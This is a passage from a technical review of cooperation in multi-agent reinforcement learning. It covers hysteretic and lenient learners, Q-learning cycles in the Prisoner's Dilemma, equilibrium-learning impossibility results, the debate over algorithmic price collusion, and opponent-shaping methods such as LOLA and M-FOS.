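$$l = 1-\exp(-KT)$$

where $K$ is a constant. On average, this works like hysteretic learning with $\rho = \exp(-KT)$. If $K = 2$ and $T$ starts at 1, $\rho$ rises from 0.14 towards 1 during training. In the Stag Hunt, a partner would at first need to cooperate only 29% of the time, but eventually 75%. If the hunters still explore at a rate above 0.5 by then, leniency will only have delayed the collapse.

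### When the rewards are random too

An optimistic agent has trouble telling whether its rewards vary because its partner is exploring or because the rewards themselves are random. In one version of the Climb Game, two agents who both play B receive 14 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 7. A hysteretic learner whose partner always plays B values this at $14/(1+\rho)$, which is more than the 11 it could get from A if $\rho$ is below 0.27.

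In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018) trained two agents to carry an object together to one of two drop zones. The first zone always gave a reward of 0.8. The second gave 1 on 60% of deliveries and 0.4 on the rest, an average of 0.76. Hysteretic agents with $\rho = 0.7$ settled on the first, better zone in only 42.5% of 40 runs.

The balance of upward and downward updates suggests why. Leaving discounting aside, a hysteretic learner with $\rho = 0.7$ values the second zone at 0.81, slightly more than the first. To rank the zones correctly, it would need $\rho$ above 0.75. But in a simpler version of the task with a fixed reward, agents with $\rho = 0.8$ often failed to coordinate at all. They averaged 529 steps per episode at the end of training, compared with 37 for $\rho = 0.7$. This left very little room for a fixed ratio that would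 both rank the zones correctly and let the agents coordinate.

Varying the amount of optimism worked better. Palmer, Bloembergen and colleagues also tried a schedule that kept $\rho$ near 0.9 for the last steps of an episode, when the random reward arrives, and lowered it to as low as 0.4 for earlier steps. These agents chose the better zone in 77.5% of runs. Lenient agents chose it in 75% of runs with ordinary exploration, and in all 40 runs with the best settings, which made them explore for longer. The last adjustment alone added about 1.7 million steps to an average run.

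These methods struggled in a harder test. Palmer and colleagues turned the Climb Game into a gridworld where two firefighters each pick up a piece of equipment, and the combination determines the reward when they reach the fire. Hysteretic learners with $\rho$ of 0.7 or 0.9 found the best combination in many runs when the agents could watch each other choose, but in only two runs when they chose out of each other's sight. Lenient agents also had trouble in the second layout. Random rewards misled them if they stayed lenient, and they suffered from relative overgeneralisation if they switched to averages.

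Palmer and colleagues proposed discarding whole episodes whose total reward is too low to have come from coordinated play. Their agents mostly reached the best combination in both layouts. However, the algorithm needs information on which equipment choice each episode belongs to, and it relies on the reward for coordinated play always being higher than the penalty for miscoordination.

### Caution about returns and damping of updates

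Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Paranoia* that caution about rewards makes cooperation harder, as we would expect if optimism helps agents cooperate. They argue that agents should instead be cautious about how much they change their policies in response to an unpredictable partner.

A cautious agent marks down an action whose rewards vary. If the partner hunts the stag with probability $q$, the reward for hunting it has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, while the hare's reward never varies. Let $\kappa$ be the weight the agent gives to this variation. It will hunt the stag only if

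$$4q-4\kappa\sqrt{q(1-q)}>3$$

With $\kappa = 0.2$, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.83, and the highest exploration rate at which cooperation survives falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Ganguly and colleagues are therefore right about the direction of the effect, but their formula divides the increase by the difference between the best and worst stag rewards, here 4. The threshold is a probability, so it shouldn't depend on the units of reward, but this division makes it do so. Without that error, the threshold is approximately $p^*+\kappa\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}$, where $p^*$ is the ordinary threshold.

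Their equation for the collapse of cooperation also has a mistake. It gives the probability of cooperating after time $t$ as

$$p(t)\approx p^*+\epsilon\exp(-\lambda\delta t)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the initial margin above the threshold, $\delta$ is the exploration rate and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. This expression falls towards $p^*$ but never crosses it, so it can't describe a collapse.

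A different equation follows if two identical agents adjust their policies by small steps. Suppose each intends to hunt the stag with probability $p$ but explores at rate $e$. It then actually hunts the stag with probability $(1-e)p+e/2$. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives the tipping point

$$p_c=\frac{0.75-e/2}{1-e}$$

At $e = 0.2$, the tipping point $p_c$ is about 0.81. Any gap between $p$ and $p_c$ grows exponentially at first. A pair that starts at 0.83 moves towards full cooperation, while a pair that starts at 0.80 moves away from it, slowly at first and then faster. At $e = 0.5$, the tipping point reaches 1, which matches the limit derived earlier.

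To prevent collapse, Ganguly and colleagues propose an algorithm called RATTL. It keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often the partner hunts the stag, and multiplies the agent's updates after its own stag hunts by

$$\tau=\frac{1}{1+\kappa\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

The update is smaller when the partner is less predictable. Since $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ cannot exceed 0.25, the reduction at $\kappa = 1$ is at most 20%.

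Ganguly and colleagues claim that this damping always lowers the threshold for cooperation. Their own starting condition leads to a different result. The algorithm compares each reward with a baseline $b$, an average of past rewards. The agent becomes more likely to hunt the stag if $\tau(4q-b)>3-b$, which puts the threshold at

$$q^*=0.75+\frac{\kappa\,\hat p(1-\hat p)(3-b)}{4}$$

Damping lowers the threshold only if $b$ is above 3. For example, if the pair has cooperated well and $b$ is 3.6, the threshold at $\kappa = 1$ and $\hat p = 0.75$ drops to 0.72 until the baseline adjusts to a less reliable partner. If $b$ is below 3, as after a bad spell, damping raises the threshold. If the baseline always equals the agent's current average reward, the threshold stays at 0.75, because both actions, and therefore their average, earn 3 there. In that case, damping can still make learning less erratic,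 but it doesn't make cooperation the better choice with a less reliable partner.

In the main experiment, agents trained for 3,000 episodes against an opponent that drew a new random strategy at every step. RATTL with $\kappa = 1$ learned to hunt the stag, and still did so more than 92% of the time when the opponent's strategy became noisier. Ordinary PPO hunted the stag about 63% of the time. With $\kappa = -1$, which amplifies the updates instead of damping them, the agent learned to hunt hares.

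This is weak evidence that damping protects cooperation between learners, because the opponent never learned. Cooperating with it may not even have been worthwhile. If the random draws favoured neither action, the opponent hunted stag half the time on average. In Ganguly and colleagues' example Stag Hunt, joint hunters earn 5, a lone stag hunter loses 5, and hunting hare earns 2. Hunting stag against such an opponent would earn 0 on average, so an agent that kept doing it would help the opponent at its own expense.

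An appendix reports what looks like the opposite result. With 40% noise in the partner's behaviour, agents with $\kappa$ of 1 or 2 fell to about 50% cooperation, while agents with no adjustment for risk stayed above 90%. The paper calls agents with positive $\kappa$ "risk-averse" in the appendix but "risk-seeking" in the main experiment. The results would be compatible if the appendix applied $\kappa$ to returns rather than updates, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it did.

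### Exploration in a shared network

Exploration during training may also affect how agents behave after training ends. Weng and Lee (2026) studied this in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using 900 agents on a square grid. At every step, each agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each, and two defectors earned 0. When only one agent defected, it earned $1+D$ and the cooperator lost $D$, with $D$ between 0.1 and 0.4.

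All the agents shared and trained one deep Q-network. The network's only input was the last actions of the agent and its neighbours. The agents chose actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated values, and a temperature setting controlled how random the choice was. The temperature fell steadily over 95,000 training steps, and Weng and Lee used its average over the first half as their measure of exploration. They then switched learning off, set the temperature to 0.1 and recorded cooperation for 5,000 steps, with 30 random seeds per condition.

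Runs with more exploration in training ended with less cooperation. At $D = 0.25$, cooperation stayed relatively high up to an exploration level of 0.2 and then declined steadily. Weng and Lee also found that the highest $D$ at which agents still cooperated more than 55% of the time fell as exploration increased. Larger populations, different network sizes, replay buffers, discount factors and optimisers changed the amount of cooperation at low exploration, but none prevented the decline.

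Weng and Lee blame partial observability and shared parameters. An agent can't tell the stage of training from the last five actions, so four cooperating neighbours might mean stable cooperation early on but a brief accident later. The shared network also has to fit conflicting experiences from all 900 agents.

The evidence for partial observability is fairly good. When the network also received the current temperature and a signal of training progress, cooperation no longer declined with exploration and even rose slightly. Either signal alone helped only at some exploration levels. This fits the StarCraft experiments, where similar signals helped networks learn from old data.

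The evidence that shared parameters cause the problem is weaker. When Weng and Lee split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, the highest tolerable $D$ partly recovered at high exploration. But these agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to lower the cut-off from 55% to 15%. They also didn't test giving every agent its own network.

Weng and Lee also tried to rule out randomness during the final test as the cause by repeating the test with what they describe as greedy choices. However, they set the temperature to 1, which makes choices more random. An agent that values one action 0.1 above the other would pick it 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 52% of the time at 1.

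The agents' incentives may explain part of the decline. Whatever a neighbour does, defecting earns $D$ more in that round, so cooperating can be worthwhile only if neighbours respond to it later. Exploration makes their responses less predictable, which weakens the reason to cooperate even if the payoffs stay the same. The decline at fixed payoffs therefore doesn't rule out incentives as the only cause, although Weng and Lee treat it as evidence that incentives alone aren't responsible. They also measured cooperation only at the end of each run, so some teams that ended up defecting may never have learned to cooperate.

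## Why self-interested learners cycle or slide back to defection

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so agents that estimate payoffs correctly should learn to defect. In practice, independent learners may cooperate for millions of rounds before learning to defect, or swing between cooperation and defection without settling. Both patterns come from how the agents' learning rules interact, and researchers study them by modeling learning as a dynamical system.

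### Where learning can lead

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one. For learning agents, the state is everything they have learned so far, such as their Q-values or network weights. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two learners by a pair of linked updates. Without randomness, these have roughly the form

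$$\theta^1_{h+1}=g^1(\theta^1_h,\theta^2_h),\qquad \theta^2_{h+1}=g^2(\theta^2_h,\theta^1_h)$$

where $\theta^i_h$ is what agent $i$ has learned after $h$ updates.

A fixed point is a state that the updates leave unchanged. It is stable if the agents return to it after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is at an unstable fixed point. In a limit cycle, the agents pass through the same series of states repeatedly. In a metastable phase, they stay near one state for so long that it looks like a stable fixed point, but they eventually leave.

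Chaotic learning stays within bounds but never settles into a repeating pattern. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) uses a precise definition called Li–Yorke chaos. It requires an uncountably infinite set of starting points in which the paths from any two points come arbitrarily close together and move apart again, infinitely often. Two teams that look almost identical at one point in training can therefore behave quite differently later.

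Exploration also adds noise, so the agents can't rest at a single point and at best settle into a fixed distribution over states. Rudd-Jones and colleagues add that noise alone can keep agents circling a point where they would otherwise settle.

### What the impossibility results prove

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that no learning rule in a large class can guarantee that players reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Such an equilibrium is the natural place for self-interested learners to end up, since no agent there can gain by changing its policy alone. The class consists of continuous, deterministic rules that compute the players' next action probabilities only from their current ones.

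The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. A continuous learning rule that always led to equilibrium would have to draw the whole space of strategy pairs, which has no hole, onto that loop, which has one. This is topologically impossible, so every continuous learning rule has some other long-run behaviour in this game, such as a cycle or a resting point that isn't an equilibrium.

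The theorem still holds for near-equilibria, where no player could gain more than about 0.09 by switching strategies when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a smaller limit on that gain, it also holds for every game whose payoffs are close enough to those of the original game.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that the theorem relies on a strong definition of convergence. Every equilibrium must be a resting point, and some quantity must fall at every step until play reaches equilibrium and have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other. The theorem still allows a rule that leads from every starting point to some equilibrium. Every game has such a rule, which picks one equilibrium and moves play straight towards it.

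However, players can follow that rule only if they already know an equilibrium, and no efficient method is known for finding one in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule always reaches equilibrium, its steps can't be computed efficiently unless equilibria are easy to find. They show that computing the steps efficiently for two families of such rules would contradict widely held beliefs in complexity theory, but the general conjecture remains open.

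None of this applies directly to Q-learners, which explore at random and whose Q-values carry information about past play. Milionis and colleagues note that some random learning rules converge almost certainly to approximate equilibria. The theorem also doesn't explain instability in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a single equilibrium.

Some learning rules converge in particular classes of games. Biggar and colleagues list potential games, two-player zero-sum games and two-player games in which one player has only two actions. In a potential game, a single function rises by exactly as much as any one player gains by switching strategies. Games with a shared reward are potential games because the reward is such a function.

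The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is a potential game. Its potential is 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when only one defects and 3 when both defect. Players who move to higher values of this potential end up defecting, so convergence to equilibrium does not preserve cooperation.

### Overreaction on two roads

Even in a potential game, agents may fail to converge if they react too strongly. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues study a large population of drivers who choose between two roads, each of which gets slower as more drivers use it. The drivers learn by multiplicative weights update, a standard rule that shifts probability towards the cheaper action. If a share $x$ of them takes the first road today and $b$ is the equilibrium share, tomorrow's share is

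$$x'=\frac{x}{x+(1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}$$

where $a$ grows with the learning rate and the amount of traffic.

Suppose the equilibrium is an even split and 60% of drivers start on the first road. With $a = 4$, the share is 50.1% the next day. With $a = 20$, it drops to 17%, jumps to 99%, falls to 1% and keeps swinging, because almost everyone moves to whichever road was emptier the day before. The even split is stable only if $a$ is below 8. More generally, such swings typically become chaotic when the population is large enough.

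Adjusting the learning rate does not necessarily prevent chaos. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues let drivers learn fast when two roads have had similar travel times on average, and more slowly when one has been clearly better. They prove that chaos persists in large populations. A running average of the difference in travel times still settles from nearly all starting points, so a researcher who looked only at that average would miss the daily swings.

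Adaptive learning rates have worked better in small games. In an earlier method, Win or Learn Fast, agents learn faster when they are losing. This stabilises learning in two-player, two-action games, but each agent must already know an equilibrium strategy for itself.

### Cooperation that lasts because nobody tries defecting

Independent Q-learners can fail to settle even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Goll and colleagues trace this to a basic feature of the algorithm: an agent updates only the value of the action it has just taken. Each of their memoryless agents cooperates with probability

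$$\pi_C=\frac{1}{1+e^{(Q_D-Q_C)/T}}$$

where $Q_C$ and $Q_D$ are its estimates for cooperating and defecting. The temperature $T$ stays at 1 throughout, the learning rate is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.8.

Suppose both agents have cooperated for a long time. Each earns 3 per round, so $Q_C$ settles at $3/(1-0.8)=15$. If an agent hasn't tried defecting, its $Q_D$ may still be at a starting value of 0. Defecting would give a learning target of $5+0.8\times 15=17$. But the agent defects with probability $1/(1+e^{15})$, so its first defection takes about 3.3 million steps on average.

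One defection moves $Q_D$ only 1% of the way to 17, from 0 to 0.17, which cuts the average wait for the next defection to 2.8 million steps. If the partner keeps cooperating, $Q_D$ overtakes $Q_C$ after 213 defections, which take about 22 million steps. The first ten account for more than three-quarters of that time. Cooperation therefore looks almost perfect for most of the period and then collapses comparatively quickly.

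The time before cooperation breaks down varies greatly with the starting point, because early defections raise $Q_D$ before cooperation takes hold. Each one-point increase in $Q_D$ makes the next defection about 2.7 times as likely. In the run described earlier, the agents began by cooperating with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and cooperation broke down after about two million steps.

Goll and colleagues also built a deterministic model that replaces each random update with its average. When both agents start at 0.9, the model sustains mutual cooperation for far longer. This run ends at four billion steps according to the paper's text, but at 40 million according to a caption. An approximate solution of the model's equations gives about 38 million, which supports the caption.

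This cooperation is easy to exploit. If one agent began to defect in every round, the other would earn nothing by cooperating, but its $Q_C$ would fall by only 0.2% per step because the target still includes 80% of the old estimate. Starting from $Q_C = 15$ and $Q_D = 0$, the cooperating agent would cooperate for roughly 560 rounds on average before first defecting.

The only fixed point of the model lies much closer to mutual defection. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, defecting earns $5p+(1-p)-3p=1+p$ more than cooperating. Two agents with correct estimates and the same policy must therefore satisfy

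$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{1+p}}$$

which gives $p \approx 0.227$. They still cooperate this often only because they explore.

### From slow learning to endless cycles

Whether the agents settle at this fixed point depends on the discount factor. In the model, the fixed point is stable for discount factors up to about 0.75. Above that, a limit cycle forms around it, and at 0.8 any pair that starts with even slightly different policies ends up in the cycle. The fixed point stays at 0.227 because a higher discount factor raises the long-run values of both actions equally there.

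In one run at 0.8, the cycle started when the agents were cooperating with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48. Defecting earned a higher reward, so both cooperated less, and the second agent almost stopped cooperating. Against a partner that rarely cooperates, the first agent's estimates move towards 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it cooperates about 27% of the time.

The second agent's estimates should then reach 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting, and it should cooperate about 22% of the time. But it cooperated so rarely that its estimate for cooperating stayed far too low, so it defected almost constantly until about 70,000 steps into the run.

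Once that estimate catches up, the second agent cooperates more, and the first agent's rewards rise. The first agent defects more often than it cooperates, so its estimate for defecting rises faster and it stops cooperating. The second agent's rewards then fall, and its estimate for defecting drops quickly, so it cooperates even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

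A higher discount factor $\gamma$ magnifies these lags. A lasting change of 1 in an agent's reward changes the long-run value by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 5 when it is 0.8. The estimate for a rarely used action must then change by more before it is correct.

Earlier mathematical models did not show the cycles because they had agents update both estimates at every step. In those models, agents reach the fixed point within a few hundred steps at any discount factor. Two modified algorithms behave much like this. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning takes larger steps for rarely used actions, while batch Q-learning averages over many interactions, typically 1,000 to 10,000, before each update. Both make learning more stable, but the agents end up mostly defecting because they no longer have the outdated estimates that had kept them cooperating.

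The long cooperative phases also depend on the starting Q-values, and didn't occur when Goll and colleagues set these around 25, the highest possible return. When an action's estimated value starts too high, it falls each time the agent takes that action. This pushes the agent towards the other action, so both estimates stay up to date.

### Agents that remember the last round

An agent that remembers even one round can respond to a defection, which may give its partner a reason to cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer study pairs of Q-learners that choose actions based on what both did in the previous round. Each agent picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$, which never falls.

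There are 16 such strategies, but only three of them can form an equilibrium when both agents use the same one. One always defects. Another is grim trigger, which cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the last round. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both agents cooperated or both defected in the last round.

Exploration disrupts cooperation much more under grim trigger than under win-stay, lose-shift. With win-stay, lose-shift, an accidental defection leads both agents to defect once and then cooperate again. Under grim trigger, cooperation resumes only after both agents cooperate by accident in the same round. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the chance of that is one in 400, so two grim-trigger players would both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds, compared with 82% for two win-stay, lose-shift players.

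Since the agents never settle on one pair of strategies, Meylahn and Schäfer measure each pair's occupation time, the fraction of periods that the agents spend in it. Over $H$ periods, the occupation time of a pair $\pi$ is

$$O(\pi)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\{\pi_t=\pi\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the agents are using $\pi$ in period $t$ and 0 otherwise.

Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, at a low enough learning rate, the agents keep returning to every strategy pair in which each strategy is a best response to some strategy. They conjecture that the share of time spent at each pair also settles at a value that doesn't depend on the starting point. At a discount factor of 0.8, their proof covers no learning rate above 0.00003, which is less than 1/3,000 of the lowest rate in their main simulations, so the evidence at practical learning rates is numerical.

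### A boundary between cooperation and defection

Meylahn and Schäfer predict which behaviour will dominate by comparing how easily agents leave each equilibrium. An agent changes strategy when random errors in its Q-values reverse the ranking of two actions. This is most likely where the two values are closest, so Meylahn and Schäfer compare the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap under constant defection.

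The comparison is easiest to see without exploration. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a defector gains $T-R$ at once but loses $R-P$ in the next round. The smallest gap in favour of following the strategy is therefore proportional to

$$\gamma(R-P)-(T-R)$$

Under constant defection, cooperating once costs $P-S$, so the gap is proportional to that. Win-stay, lose-shift has the larger gap if

$$\gamma>\frac{(T-R)+(P-S)}{R-P}$$

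With exploration, the critical discount factor becomes

$$\gamma^c=\frac{(T-R)+(P-S)}{(1-\epsilon)\left[\left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\right)(R-P)-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(T-S)\right]}$$

For example, with $T=1$, $R=0.8$, $P=0.1$ and $S=0$, the threshold is 0.43 without exploration, 0.54 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.71 at $\epsilon = 0.2$. With more exploration, cooperation dominates only if agents give more weight to future rewards. The formula is a rule of thumb, because it compares only the gaps and ignores differences in the size of the errors.

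Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting points for each. They called an outcome cooperative if the agents spent most of their time in cooperative strategies, counting only the five most relevant strategy pairs. They scored the predictions by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for cooperative and uncooperative outcomes. Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of its actual cases that were correctly predicted. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95, whereas a rule that always makes the same prediction scores at most 0.5.

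However, this result depends on a broad definition of cooperation. The strategies that Meylahn and Schäfer count as cooperative include one that cooperates only after mutual defection. Without exploration, two agents using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When Meylahn and Schäfer instead required mutual cooperation in at least half of all periods, the score fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. The score for predicting whether mutual defection would fill most periods was about 0.95. The boundary therefore predicts well whether agents will escape constant defection, but is much less reliable for predicting whether they will mostly cooperate.

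Part of the difference comes from periods in which only one agent cooperates. Each agent is the cooperator in half of these periods, so on average it earns $(T+S)/2$ in them, usually more than it earns from mutual defection. Barfuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* that alternating between cooperation and defection is better than constant cooperation in some repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Meylahn and Schäfer always set $R$ above $(T+S)/2$, so constant cooperation is better here.

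### Why the two studies differ

The two studies reach different conclusions about cooperation mainly because their agents differ in memory. An agent without memory can't respond to its partner's last action, so mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium. Agents that remember one round can punish a defection and then forgive it, which makes cooperation an equilibrium for some payoffs.

The payoffs also matter. Under the payoffs Goll and colleagues use, an agent that defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 at once and loses 2 in the next round. Because agents discount the later loss, defecting is always a net gain, so win-stay, lose-shift isn't an equilibrium. The boundary gives the same result, since it would require a discount factor of at least 1.5, and a discount factor can't exceed 1. Adding one round of memory to the agents in that study would probably not be enough to make cooperation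 dominate.

The agents also explore differently. Even at a fixed temperature, the chance of defecting fell to one in 3.3 million as the gap between an agent's estimates grew. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an agent tries its less favoured action about once every 20 rounds, however large that gap is. A memoryless agent that explored this way with a partner that always cooperated would come to prefer defecting after about 4,300 rounds, instead of 22 million at the fixed temperature.

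### The dispute over pricing algorithms

The same issues arise when competing sellers let algorithms set their prices. Sellers cooperate when they keep prices high, at their customers' expense. According to Meylahn and Schäfer's review, Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) found that Q-learning sellers can keep prices above the competitive level and punish a seller that undercuts. Abada and Lambin (2023) and Lambin (2024) argue that fading exploration is a key cause of the high prices, and that the apparent punishments may be a by-product of learning.

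The two explanations differ on whether undercutting is profitable. If high prices are an equilibrium, a seller that undercuts loses more from its rival's response than it gains at first. If high prices result from fading exploration, undercutting may be profitable, but the sellers have stopped experimenting before finding this out. The long cooperative phases in Goll and colleagues' experiments are a clear case of the second mechanism, even though nobody programmed the exploration to fade.

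Studies in this dispute also differ in whether the algorithms have memory and whether they keep exploring. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) contrasts the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' work, which have memory and gradually stop exploring, with the agents in Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), which have no memory but keep exploring. Compte argues that sellers without memory can't sustain high prices once exploration fades, so a result from one set-up may not carry over to the other.

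Compte's own agents have no memory and keep exploring. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they typically alternate between periods with much cooperation and "Q-traps", in which they mostly defect. To escape a trap, both agents have to try cooperating at the same time, and random variation in each agent's own payoffs makes this harder.

Compte then lets each agent's owner add a fixed bias towards some actions, such as cooperating. A strong bias makes an agent easy to exploit, but a moderate one can benefit the owner overall by keeping the agents out of traps. In Compte's equilibria, agents can cooperate far more than ordinary Q-learners do. Cooperation can therefore be stable when owners choose between algorithms, even if defecting is always better in a single round.

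Meylahn and Schäfer show that Q-learners can cooperate even when their exploration doesn't fade. This weakens the argument that high prices would disappear if sellers kept experimenting, but it doesn't show that the high prices in earlier studies were equilibria. They also don't claim to have demonstrated collusion, which would require showing that firms have a reason to use such algorithms. They tested only the two-action Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed payoffs, whereas real sellers choose among many prices and face changing demand.

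## Training agents to anticipate how others adapt

Independent learners come to defect partly because each one treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, an agent that defects against a cooperator immediately gains 2 points. It also teaches its partner to defect, but its update doesn't include this effect. With opponent shaping, the agent still maximises its own reward, but its update includes how its behaviour affects what its partner learns.

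### The term that ordinary learning omits

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two agents' policy parameters and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. An independent learner with step size $\delta$ moves by $\delta\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, its return after the partner's next update. It assumes that the partner is an independent learner, so that

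$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

For a small step, a first-order expansion gives

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The partner's step $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, so differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ produces a term that ordinary gradient ascent lacks:

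$$\Delta\theta_1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

The new term multiplies how much agent 1 gains when the partner's parameters change by how agent 1's parameters alter the direction of the partner's learning. The full derivative has one more term, which LOLA drops, describing how the partner's step changes agent 1's own gradient. An agent that kept only the dropped term would predict the partner's step and respond to it without trying to influence it.

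For example, suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Agent 1 answers a cooperative move with cooperation with probability $x$, and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their long-run average rewards are

$$V_1=1+4q-xq-xq^2,\qquad V_2=1-q+4xq-xq^2$$

At $x=q=0.5$, the slope of $V_1$ in $x$ is $-0.75$, so an independent learner would reciprocate less. But raising $x$ makes cooperation more worthwhile for the partner, and agent 1 benefits when the partner cooperates. Each effect has a slope of 3, so LOLA adds $9\eta$ to the slope of $V_1$. If $\eta$ is above 0.083, the slope becomes positive and agent 1 reciprocates more. Only predicting the partner's step would give a slope of $-0.75-\eta$, which pushes agent 1 further towards defection.

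Memory is essential here. If agent 1 cooperated with a fixed probability regardless of past moves, raising that probability would make defection more attractive to its partner under these payoffs, and LOLA's extra term would also favour defection.

Foerster and colleagues therefore gave their agents a memory of the previous round. Each agent scored −1 per round when both cooperated and −2 when both defected. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17.

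LOLA also worked less well when agents had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins on a small grid. Each has its own colour and loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that colour. Independent learners picked up coins of either colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to infer them.

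### When both agents shape

Two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is an independent learner. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) examined whether this mistake explains why LOLA can move agents away from a stable fixed point.

Their simplest example is the Tandem game, in which two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and try to minimise the losses

$$L_1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L_2=(x+y)^2-2y$$

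Each player benefits from raising its own number, but the sum adds to both players' losses. Independent learners can settle anywhere on the line $x+y=1$, where their average loss is 0. A LOLA agent on that line predicts that if it raises its number, the other agent will lower its own. Both agents predict this, so both numbers rise. If each agent assumes that its partner's learning rate is 0.1, the updates are zero only where $x+y\approx 1.31$, and the average loss there is 0.41.

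One correction is to assume that the partner is also a LOLA agent, then that it assumes the same about its own partner, and so on. The resulting updates don't always converge as levels are added. In the Tandem game with an assumed learning rate of 1, the update roughly doubles in size with each level.

Willi and colleagues instead trained neural networks to find a pair of updates that are each correct given the other. This method, COLA, converged at learning rates for which LOLA diverged. But they proved that such updates can still move away from stable fixed points, as happened in the Tandem game. Wrong assumptions about the partner therefore can't be the only cause of the instability.

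Whether agents cooperate at all also depends on the assumed learning rate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the methods that Willi and colleagues compared ended in mutual defection at a rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, COLA came close to the best total payoff, while repeated levels of LOLA diverged. In the worked example above, too, the shaping term outweighs the temptation to defect only if $\eta$ is large enough. If the designer picks a rate well above the partner's real one, the agent will overestimate its influence.

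### Treating many updates as one episode

LOLA accounts for only the partner's next update. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats a long series of the partner's updates as one episode of a larger game. At each step of the larger game, the shaper picks a policy, the agents play an episode of the original game, and the partner updates. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the shaper to maximise its total reward over, say, 100 of these steps.

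This method, M-FOS, doesn't need derivatives of the partner's update or a model of how the partner learns, because the shaper experiences the results of that learning, though in small games it does observe the partner's current policy. Training the shaper requires restarting the partner and letting it learn many times, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real partner. In 2023, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* simplified the design into a method called SHAPER, in which one recurrent network both plays the game and keeps track of how the partner has changed. Kim and colleagues' FURTHER, described earlier, extends the time horizon to the indefinite future.

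Against independent learners, M-FOS discovered extortion, a type of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner ties the two players' rewards together so that it always gains more than its partner. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone and 0 after mutual defection. Whatever the partner does, the extortioner's average reward exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does. The partner's best response is to cooperate in every round, which earns it 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. A partner that learns from its own rewards will therefore learn to cooperate with an agent that exploits it.

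When two M-FOS agents train together, they are again independent learners, now in the larger game. Learning is unstable, and the outcome depends heavily on their starting points. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each M-FOS agent with an independent learner, then gradually replaced that learner with another M-FOS agent, which led to cooperation.

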